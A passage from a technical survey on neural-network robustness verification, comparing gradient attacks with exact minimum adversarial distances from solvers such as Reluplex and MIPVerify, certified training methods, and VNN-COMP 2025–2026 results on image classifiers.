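The last column averages the percentage improvement from each search, so it differs from the percentage difference between the two means. In the six finished L1 searches on the standard network, the means differ by only about 11 percent, but the average improvement is 35 percent, because a large percentage improvement on a short distance barely changes the mean. Carlini and colleagues ignored these six searches as too few, so their conclusion that the attack comes within about 12 percent of the optimum is based on the other three rows.

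Each search returns the upper end of its final range, so d* may be smaller than the returned value by up to the tolerance of 0.001. That is 2.6 percent of the mean distance on the standard network under L∞, so the attack's true gap there may be slightly larger than measured.

### Why gradient descent missed the optimum

In many searches, the closest adversarial example was 30 or 40 percent closer to the original input than the one the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the attack getting stuck in local minima, as in the one-input networks where the gradient attack settled on the wrong side.

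They checked this by changing where the attack started. Gradient descent found the closest example when they first moved the original image a small step towards it. Random first steps didn't help much, probably because an MNIST image has so many pixels. In the one-input network where d* is 0.4, a random step goes the right way half the time, but in 784 dimensions it typically covers only about 1/28 of its length in any particular direction, so it brings the image hardly any nearer to the closest example.

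When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for the others too. On the adversarially trained network under L∞, the true closest examples for the image of a 9 were 21 to 47 percent closer than the ones the attack found. In the most extreme cases of this kind, gradient descent began by moving away from the closest example for most of the target labels. The 90 searches in each set are far from independent because they come from only ten images, and one difficult image can produce nine bad results. The average of 11.6 percent is therefore less certain than an average of 90 independent results would be.

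### Whether adversarial training moved the examples away

Reluplex finished on both networks under L∞ for 35 of the 90 pairs of image and target label. The mean d* for these pairs was 0.039 on the standard network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, 4.2 times as large. Carlini and colleagues call this a 423 percent improvement, though the increase is 323 percent.

The attack alone would have given almost the same answer, since its mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. But without d*, nobody could have ruled out that adversarial training had merely made this attack less effective. On the 35 pairs, the exact search improved on the attack by 12.3 percent for the standard network and 11.2 percent for the adversarially trained one. The attack was therefore about equally effective on both networks, and adversarial training did increase the minimum distance.

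Adversarial training made the distance smaller for 7 of the 35 pairs, by 12.8 percent on average. A defence that helps on average can therefore make some images easier to attack. Carlini and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test a defence on many images, but they leave open how to choose a representative set.

They also describe the result as a proof that the defence works against all future attacks, but this holds only for these pairs.

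### What the unfinished searches could hide

More than half of the L∞ searches on the standard network ran out of time. If those were the hard cases, both conclusions could be wrong for them. Carlini and colleagues also give averages over all 90 searches, using the smallest distance found before time ran out for each unfinished search. Subtracting the finished searches' contribution gives the averages for the unfinished ones.

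| Network and distance | Attack's mean distance, finished searches | Attack's mean distance, unfinished searches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 0.211 | 0.29 |
| Standard, L1 | 1.94 | 7.95 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 6.44 | 12.5 |

In all four sets, Reluplex finished mainly on inputs for which the attack had found a nearby adversarial example. We would expect this, since a larger search region leaves more ReLUs unstable.

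Leaving out the unfinished searches probably does little harm to the estimate of how far the attack is from the true minimum distance. Including them lowers the mean improvement on the standard network from 11.6 to 6.0 percent over all 90 searches. This doesn't mean the attack did better on the unfinished ones, because they had improved on it by about 2 percent when time ran out and might have improved by much more. The adversarially trained network gives better evidence, because only nine of its L∞ searches failed to finish and the rest had the same average improvement of 11.6 percent. Those nine would have to average about 45 percent to raise the overall figure to 15 percent.

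The factor of 4.2 is more open to doubt because the 35 pairs behind it had to finish on the standard network. This favours pairs with a small d* on that network, and the defence has more room to increase a small distance. Over all 90 pairs, the attack's mean distance is 0.063 on the standard network and 0.219 on the defended one, a factor of 3.5, compared with 4.3 on the selected pairs.

The published averages also give a lower bound on the effect of adversarial training across all 90 pairs. On the adversarially trained network, the 81 finished searches had a mean distance of 0.193, so the mean d* over all pairs would be at least 0.17 even if the other nine distances were zero. On the standard network, the smallest distances found average 0.061, so the mean d* is at most 0.061. Adversarial training therefore raised the mean d* by a factor of at least 2.8. If the attack overestimated the minimum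 distance by a similar proportion on the unfinished pairs as on the finished ones, the factor was about 3.5.

Carlini and colleagues expected Reluplex to take longer on the adversarially trained network, since its searches started from larger distances, but it finished far more often there. They suspected that this network relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. To test this, they counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example. They found no statistically significant difference between the networks and did not identify the cause.

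### UG100: eighteen networks and two datasets

In 2023, Marro and Lombardi knew of only one earlier study, by Carlini and colleagues, that had compared an attack with exact distances. Their own comparison covers 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, and they released the resulting adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100.

Marro and Lombardi wanted to know whether a heuristic attack could replace an exact one in Counter-Attack, their method for checking inputs at prediction time. Counter-Attack runs an attack on each input and flags the input if the attack finds an adversarial example within a chosen distance. For this purpose, an attack that always overestimated the minimum distance by 10 percent would be as useful as an exact one, because the user could divide the result by 1.1. They therefore measured both how much heuristic attacks overestimate the distance and how predictable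 the overestimate is.

For each dataset, Marro and Lombardi trained three network designs in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra penalty and pruning meant to make the ReLUs easier for a solver. The networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and their layer sizes imply between 100 and 1,800 ReLUs. For each image, they ran seven heuristic attacks and kept the closest adversarial example, then ran MIPVerify to find the true minimum L∞ distance, with a two-hour limit for the main run. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

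Keeping the networks small enough for the solver reduced their accuracy. With ordinary training, they reached 89.6 to 95.9 percent on MNIST but only 47.9 to 55.8 percent on CIFAR-10. With the extra penalty and pruning, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to between 32.3 and 37.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Every network was tested on the same images, so many of the CIFAR-10 distances start from an image that the network already mislabels. These distances measure how stable the network's answer is, even when it is wrong. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months choosing designs that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish, so these networks are easier to solve than a random selection would be.

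#### How close the attacks came

The mean distance found by the pool of attacks was 4.09 percent above the optimum on MNIST and 2.21 percent above it on CIFAR-10. The excess for individual networks ranged from 0.26 to 8.76 percent.

No single attack did as well as the pool. The table gives each attack's mean excess when run alone and the pool's excess without that attack.

| Attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, pool without it |
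|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 11.0% | 4.3% | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 4.4% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 6.8% | 509% | 2.5% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Fast gradient (one step) | 44.4% | 4.1% | 31.8% | 2.2% |
| Random noise | 414% | 4.1% | 1,207% | 2.2% |

An attack that is weak by itself can still improve a pool of attacks. On MNIST, the Brendel–Bethge attack was only the fourth best alone, but removing it raised the pool's excess over the true minimum distance more than removing any other attack. It starts from an input that is already adversarial and works back towards the original image, so it can succeed where attacks that start from the original go the wrong way. The one-step attack and random noise added nothing to the pool on either dataset.

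The attack's settings also mattered. On CIFAR-10, Brendel–Bethge overshot the true minimum distance by 509 percent with the slow, thorough settings used for the table, but by 51 percent with fewer iterations and a much larger step. Someone who ran only this attack with the thorough settings would have thought the networks were about six times as robust as they were.

The faster settings worked almost as well for the whole pool. They took about eight hours on one desktop computer and gave an excess of 4.65 percent on MNIST and 2.04 percent on CIFAR-10. The slower settings' extra computation hardly narrowed the gap, so these attacks seem to level off slightly above the true minimum. Without d*, a researcher who saw the results stop improving could easily mistake the distance reached for that minimum.

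Marro and Lombardi also report that the excess was below 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, in 80 percent of MNIST cases and 98 percent of CIFAR-10 cases. But an excess just under 1/255 can be a large share of d* on CIFAR-10, where the distances they plot for one network reach only about 0.03, less than eight such steps.

#### How predictable the overshoot was

The pool's distance is nearly a linear function of the true distance. R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, so a line could correct most of the overshoot.

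Because a high R² doesn't rule out rare large errors, Marro and Lombardi also fitted lines meant to lie above a chosen share of the true distances. They fitted each line on four fifths of the images and tested it on the rest. For the cautious lines, meant to lie above only 1 percent of the true distances, the actual share was between 0.9 and 1.2 percent on all 18 networks. Lines meant to lie above 99 percent were less accurate. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the line lay above only 90 percent of the true distances.

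The cautious line matters most for safety because it gives a distance within which an adversarial example is unlikely. But it is only a statistical estimate for images like those used to fit it. Marro and Lombardi say their results are not guaranteed to hold for other data or other defended networks.

### Whether the dropped images change the UG100 result

Marro and Lombardi left out the 11.95 percent of MNIST cases and 16.30 percent of CIFAR-10 cases for which MIPVerify failed to prove an optimum. They had also removed every image on which the solver crashed for at least one network.

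There is reason to expect bias because Marro and Lombardi saved time by limiting the solver's search to slightly more than the distance the attacks had found. This can't make a proven optimum wrong, because any closer example lies inside the limit. But if the attacks had greatly overestimated the minimum distance for an image, the solver had a larger region to search and was more likely to run out of time. The search limit could therefore have excluded the images on which the attacks did worst.

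The results for each network allow a partial test. Each cell gives the share of images solved, then the pool's mean excess on those images.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial with penalty and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 95.4%, 1.5% | 99.6%, 2.5% | 82.5%, 2.1% |
| MNIST B | 74.6%, 3.4% | 85.7%, 4.3% | 75.6%, 4.8% |
| MNIST C | 86.2%, 4.5% | 97.3%, 8.8% | 95.6%, 4.8% |
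| CIFAR-10 A | 81.2%, 1.6% | 82.5%, 4.4% | 92.7%, 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 56.3%, 1.4% | 58.9%, 3.2% | 81.7%, 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 100%, 2.1% | 100%, 3.1% | 100%, 2.4% |

If the solver had mainly dropped images with large gaps, networks with few dropped images should show larger gaps. The CIFAR-10 results show a slight sign of this. The average gap is 2.5 percent for the three versions of network C, where the solver finished every image, and 2.0 percent for network B, where it dropped between 18 and 44 percent of the images. But C is a different and smaller network, and even its gaps are small. The largest gap on any network, 8.8 percent, occurred where the solver finished 97 percent of the images.

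By a rough calculation, the attacks would have to overshoot the true minimum distance by about 50 percent on the dropped images to raise the mean excess to 10 percent on either dataset. That is far above the mean excess for any of the 18 networks, so the average result seems reliable. It is less reliable for CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training, where an excess of about 21 percent on the dropped images would raise the mean to 10 percent.

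These results do not limit how large the error can be on a single image. Attacks that usually find distances 2 percent above the minimum could find distances far above it on a few of the dropped images, and an attacker would look for those images.

### Measurements since UG100

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measured how minimum distances vary from image to image. The study used 12 fully connected MNIST networks and up to 100 training and 100 test images for each, excluding images that the network misclassified. For each of the 2,301 cases, a complete verifier searched a grid of L∞ distances 0.002 apart, with a one-hour limit per query. It found d* to within one grid step in all but 61 cases. The training images averaged about three and a half hours of processor time each.

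This study dropped far fewer cases than the earlier ones, but its grid is too coarse to show how good the attacks are. At a distance of 0.04, one grid step is 5 percent of the distance, which is more than the average gap in UG100.

The results support Carlini and colleagues' warning about small samples. An image that is hard to attack on one network may be easy to attack on another. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the images' distances averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 1 would mean the same order on both networks. For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. If that held generally, a modest sample would be enough to estimate how many images lie very close to a decision boundary. But in Bosman and colleagues' later experiments, most of the adversarially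 trained networks did not follow this pattern.

Bosman and colleagues also found that adversarial training generally made verification slower, whereas the 2017 study found the opposite. In UG100, the solver finished a larger share of images after adversarial training on every network design where it had previously left any unsolved. It isn't clear what explains the disagreement, because the three studies used different networks and solvers, and Bosman and colleagues trained some of their MNIST networks against changes of 0.2 or 0.3, compared with 0.05 in UG100. On CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images, complete verification took too long for Bosman and colleagues to get dependable distributions.

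Under L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, the minimum can be found exactly, without a tolerance. For some images in *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier proved that no change to ε pixels alters the label, and an integer program found an adversarial example with ε + 1 changed pixels. Pixel counts are whole numbers, so the minimum distance for those images is exactly ε + 1.

Another approach is to build a model whose best perturbation can be derived mathematically. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) does this with toy models and compares the direction of each attack's perturbation with the optimal one by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For two model sizes, PGD under L2 scored 0.95 and 0.97, while an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone scored 0.86 and 0.79. These scores compare directions at a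 fixed perturbation size, so they don't show how far an attack would overshoot d*.

For large networks, researchers still compare attacks with each other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that existing sets of attacks such as AutoAttack give no evidence of how close they come to the optimum. Like Cinà and colleagues, they run a large pool of attacks, here on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and use the smallest distance found for each image as the reference. They then choose a combination of attacks that needs less computation and comes as close as possible to these distances within a fixed number of passes through the network. Under L2, with 4,000 passes, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended models that they had not used to choose it.

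Scionis and colleagues give a perfect score to a combination that matches the whole pool. The UG100 pool would therefore score perfectly against itself, although its distances on MNIST were about 4 percent above the true minimum. The excess on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models is unknown.

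## Experiments at a fixed perturbation size

Most studies choose a radius ε in advance and check whether each test image has an adversarial example within it, instead of measuring d* for every image. This takes one call to a complete verifier per image, whereas a binary search for d* takes about ten. Only images whose d* is close to ε need very tight bounds. But the results hold only for that radius, and two networks that do equally well at 0.1 may differ a great deal at 0.12.

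### From single answers to robust accuracy

If the verifier settles every image, the study gives the exact robust accuracy at ε. Otherwise, some images have a known adversarial example, some have a certificate of robustness, and the rest are undecided.

Suppose a network mislabels 10 of 200 test images before anyone alters them. A study might then proceed like this:

| Method so far | Mislabelled anyway | Adversarial example found | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
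|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 10 | 50 | 0 | 140 | 0 to 70% |
| Plus a fast incomplete verifier | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 45 to 70% |
| Plus a complete verifier with a short time limit | 10 | 52 | 118 | 20 | 59 to 69% |
| Complete verifier without a limit | 10 | 58 | 132 | 0 | 66% |

The gap between the upper and lower figures is the share of images left undecided, because finding an adversarial example for one of these images lowers the upper figure and certifying it raises the lower one. Many papers report only the lower figure, as "provable" or "certified" accuracy, which depends on the time limit and the computer as well as the network.

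### The first exact figures for a test set

Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify, their integer-programming verifier, on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Their networks ranged from a single layer of 500 ReLUs to a residual network (one in which some signals skip layers) with 107,496 ReLUs. Some were trained adversarially, and others were trained with provable defences based on a linear or a semidefinite relaxation.

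For an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with the linear relaxation, the solver determined whether each of the 10,000 test images was robust at an L∞ distance of 0.1. It found that 4.38 percent were not, including the 1.89 percent that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. The best previous bounds on the 4.38 percent figure were 4.11 percent from below, using projected gradient descent (PGD), and 5.82 percent from above, using certificates. The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

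The difference between PGD and the solver is only 0.27 points, but it grows with the radius. The next table covers four networks of the same design, each trained for the radius at which it was tested. The last column leaves out the images that the network mislabels even without a perturbation.

| ε | Mislabelled unaltered | Not robust, according to PGD | Not robust, exact | Share of attackable images that PGD missed |
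|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a perturbation size of 0.4, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 976 images that had one. On every network tested, the solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

PGD mostly missed images whose d* was only slightly below ε. It starts from a random point in the permitted region and succeeds if that point lies on a slope leading down to an adversarial example. Such slopes tend to take up less of the region when the nearest example is close to the edge. In the two-ReLU example network, the closest adversarial example is at x = −0.4, and only starting points to the left of −0.2 lead there. Those points make up 38 percent of the region at ε = 0.8 but 26 percent at ε = 0.41.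 Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside ε, so that it looks robust under PGD.

On CIFAR-10, the solver left a few images undecided:

| Network and radius | Mislabelled unaltered | Not robust, according to PGD | Not robust, according to the solver | Previous upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,244 ReLUs, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84 to 50.20% | 53.59% |
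| 107,496 ReLUs, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29 to 77.60% | 78.52% |

The large network's robust accuracy is therefore between 22.40 and 22.71 percent, a very narrow range for a network of that size. But the network labels only 27 percent of unaltered images correctly.

### Why a network with 107,496 ReLUs could be solved

Size predicted the solver's difficulties badly. The smallest network in the next table was by far the hardest.

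| Network | ε | ReLUs | Unstable (mean per image) | Median number of subproblems | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear relaxation | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 (1.8%) | 0 | 0.31% |
| MNIST, linear relaxation | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 0 | 0.01% |
| MNIST, linear relaxation | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 0 | none |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 (11%) | 0 | 3.00% |
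| MNIST, semidefinite relaxation | 0.1 | 500 | 298 (60%) | 39 | 16.45% |

A median of zero means that the solver never branched for at least half the images, because the bounds computed beforehand were enough to decide the answer. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over all valid inputs instead of the small region around each image, the median for the third network rose from 0 to 65.

In the CIFAR-10 network, about 96,000 of the ReLUs were always on within the permitted region and another 9,500 were always off, so the network was almost linear near any given image. It still had more unstable ReLUs than any other network in the table, yet the solver averaged only 15 seconds per image, compared with 312 for the 500-ReLU network. This is probably because it was trained against a linear relaxation. Such training favors networks whose relaxation is tight, and the solver gets its bounds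 from the same kind of relaxation. On the 500-ReLU network, the solver could not rule out any of the nine rival labels in advance.

For that network, a different verifier had certified 372 images on which MIPVerify ran out of time. A certificate is valid whichever program produced it, so adding these would lower the upper bound on the share of non-robust images from 30.81 to 27.09 percent. Maleki and colleagues use the same fact to combine incomplete verifiers in a cascade, which also cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes in their MNIST example.

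### Training a network to be easy to check

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in the 500-ReLU network were close to zero. When they set the smallest 80 percent of the first layer's weights and 25 percent of the second's to zero, test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent, while the share of undecided images fell from 16.45 to 3.23 percent.

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to be easier to verify. They started from an adversarially trained MNIST network. MIPVerify could certify only 19 of its first 100 images at ε = 0.1, with a limit of one hour per image. Penalising large weights during training and removing tiny ones afterwards raised the certified share to 89 percent of the full test set, with a limit of two minutes per image. Test accuracy fell only slightly, from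 99.17 to 98.99 percent.

They then added a penalty for unstable ReLUs. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input, their product is negative only when the ReLU counts as unstable. The penalty for each ReLU is

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With bounds of −1 and 2 the penalty is 0.76, and with bounds of 1 and 3 it is almost −1. Unlike a plain count of unstable ReLUs, this function changes smoothly, so gradient-based training can reduce it. The bounds come from a form of interval arithmetic, which may treat a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse.

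| Dataset and ε | Penalty | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified within 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | no | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | yes | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
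| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

Xiao and colleagues report that the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10, counting only the main search. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, search time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds per image, but setting up each problem took another 4 to 10 seconds, so the total time fell by less than a factor of four. A heavier penalty made the search 65 times faster but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

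The last two rows of the table are the hardest to interpret. The certified share nearly tripled, but test accuracy fell by ten percentage points and accuracy under attack by four and a half. True robust accuracy is between 7.09 and 31.28 percent for the first network and between 20.27 and 26.78 percent for the second. The penalty made robustness easier to prove, but it may have made the network less robust. This doubt does not arise on MNIST, where accuracy under attack stayed the same or rose slightly.

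### Attack, relaxation and exact solver on the same networks

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* compares three methods on MNIST networks with two layers of 100 ReLUs: PGD, MIPVerify with a one-hour limit, and the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. The figures below are robust accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Training | ε | Upper bound from PGD | Range from the exact solver | Lower bound from the best relaxation |
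|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.94% | 86.52 to 89.84% | 73.59% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33 to 79.57% | 34.30% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96 to 46.63% | 2.05% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63 to 83.75% | 38.41% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.4 | 18.15% | 16.83% | 16.38% |

The first three rows describe one network with only 200 ReLUs, yet the share of images the solver leaves undecided rises from 3 percent to 41 percent as the radius grows from 0.02 to 0.05. On the networks trained with the linear relaxation, the solver decides every image, and even the relaxation alone comes within three percentage points of the exact figure.

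On the ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, the solver's adversarial examples lower PGD's estimate of robust accuracy by less than half a point. PGD's error on these networks could be larger, because the images that the solver left undecided may be the ones on which PGD fails. The table gives exact robust accuracy only for the relaxation-trained networks, where PGD overestimates it by one to two and a half points across the four radii tested.

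The comparison also lists a 500-ReLU network as adversarially trained. Its test error, PGD result and solver bounds are identical to those Tjeng and colleagues report for their network trained with a semidefinite relaxation, so it is probably the same network under another label.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The leading certified training methods no longer minimise a strict upper bound on the worst-case error. They mix the loss on adversarial examples with a loss from interval bound propagation, and adjust the balance. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network on adversarial examples. They then train the final network to give the same label probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while a small interval-bound term keeps it verifiable. They evaluated the method with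 AutoAttack and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher: test accuracy | Teacher: under attack | Student: test accuracy | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
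| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The student's attacked and certified accuracy differ by at most 3.3 points, so its true robust accuracy is known quite closely. The teacher's gap is almost as large as its attacked accuracy. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images, that result is compatible with a true certification rate of up to about a quarter. Still, nobody has shown that the teacher's robust accuracy at 2/255 is close to the 72 percent it keeps under attack.

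If the teacher's attacked accuracy is its true robust accuracy, choosing a network that can be certified lowers robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points on the two photographic datasets. It causes no loss on MNIST at 0.3, where the student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's attacked accuracy. Ordinary accuracy falls more, by 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some of these losses may be specific to ReLU networks. SortNet, a design that limits how fast the output can change with the input, reaches 40.39 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is higher than the student's accuracy under attack.

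Attacked and certified accuracy can also rank methods differently. Melis and colleagues retrained an earlier distillation method, CC-Dist, with the same teacher and settings as their own method. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack (69.97 percent against 68.38) but lower certified accuracy (59.80 percent against 65.20). The size of the certified difference is uncertain, because the settings had been tuned for their method and CC-Dist's original paper reports a certified accuracy of 64.60 percent.

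These certified figures may still leave robust images undecided. To settle every image, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, speed up MIPVerify by checking several images together. Their tool, BaVerLy, groups images of the same class that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It computes bounds for each image separately up to a middle layer, then solves one integer program over the remaining layers for the whole group. If the program finds no way to change the label, every image in the group is certified. Otherwise the solution identifies one suspect image, which BaVerLy checks alone before continuing with the rest.

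On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than checking the images one by one, and up to 4.1 times faster. An adversarially trained network with 3,604 ReLUs labelled 88 of the first 100 MNIST test images correctly, and BaVerLy proved exactly 69 of those robust at ε = 0.1. DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, could prove only 56 robust, so it would have understated robust accuracy by 13 points.

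BaVerLy took 19.3 hours on those 100 images and MIPVerify took 27.9, both using eight processor threads. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also took 2.4 hours to settle 100 images for a CIFAR-10 network with 7,144 ReLUs, and proved 49 of the 50 correctly labelled ones robust. The radius there was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so no other 8-bit image lies within that radius.

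## How large a network the solvers handle, and whether their answers hold in deployment

Every exact figure so far depends on a solver that finished and gave a correct answer. The best public evidence on how often solvers finish comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on the same questions, on rented machines of equal cost, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. The competition also reveals some wrong answers, and other researchers have built networks specifically to make solvers give them.

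### How the competition works

Each question consists of a network, a region of permitted inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. For image classifiers, the question is usually whether an adversarial example exists within a given L∞ distance of one image. A tool can prove that none exists, return one, or stop without an answer.

Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks (sets of related questions) in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The time limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 images allows an average of less than two minutes per image.

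A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reported an adversarial example has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. If the example is valid, every tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportional share, so all benchmarks count equally.

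With these numbers, guessing that a network is robust is worthwhile only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. But a false proof incurs no penalty if no tool finds the adversarial example that would refute it.

### The rankings in 2025 and 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on a larger edition, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The regular track had 3,373 questions. The table shows the eight highest-placed tools of 2026 that either competed in both years or finished in the top two.

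| Tool | Score in 2025 (of 1,600) | Score in 2026 (of 2,400) | Correct answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 559 |

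α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier with GPU bounds, won both years. In 2026 it answered 94 percent of the questions and had the top score, alone or shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it combines techniques from earlier verifiers, including integer programming and optimised bounds.

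The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs a gradient attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds once, without branching. It found 1,007 adversarial examples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. The more elaborate methods therefore matter mainly for the proofs, which an exact attack needs and a heuristic attack lacks.

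### Proofs that the scoring could not settle

In the 2025 results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 questions. α,β-CROWN returned adversarial examples for 29, so at least 19 questions received contradictory answers. NNV still received no penalty under the main scoring and got the full 100 points, which left α,β-CROWN with 67.9.

The organisers had found that the same input can produce different outputs on different hardware, so an example that was adversarial on one machine may fail the check on another. They therefore published a second scoring that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶ in the check. Under this scoring, 19 of NNV's answers were wrong, and α,β-CROWN then had the top score on all 16 benchmarks. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437.

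If the organisers tolerate inputs slightly outside the permitted region, one tool can correctly prove that the region contains no adversarial example while another gets credit for finding one. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers check the output in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the output misses its condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but its example doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

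These rules can't settle a disagreement when no counterexample is available. One 2026 benchmark uses vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. Its proposers had removed the images on which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. ACT, which ranked tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 remaining images, whereas α,β-CROWN completed proofs for 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, but nobody refuted any of its claims on this one. They may all be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way, because a tool that always answered "robust" would have had the same score on this benchmark.

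### How the best tool did on image classifiers

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image benchmarks in 2026. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues give no single radius.

| Benchmark | Parameters | L∞ radius | Questions | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | – | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | – | 200 | 63.5% | 16.5% | 20% |
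| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | – | 200 | 69.5% | 19% | 11.5% |
| Convolutional networks with certified training | – | 1/255 to 8/255 | 60 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
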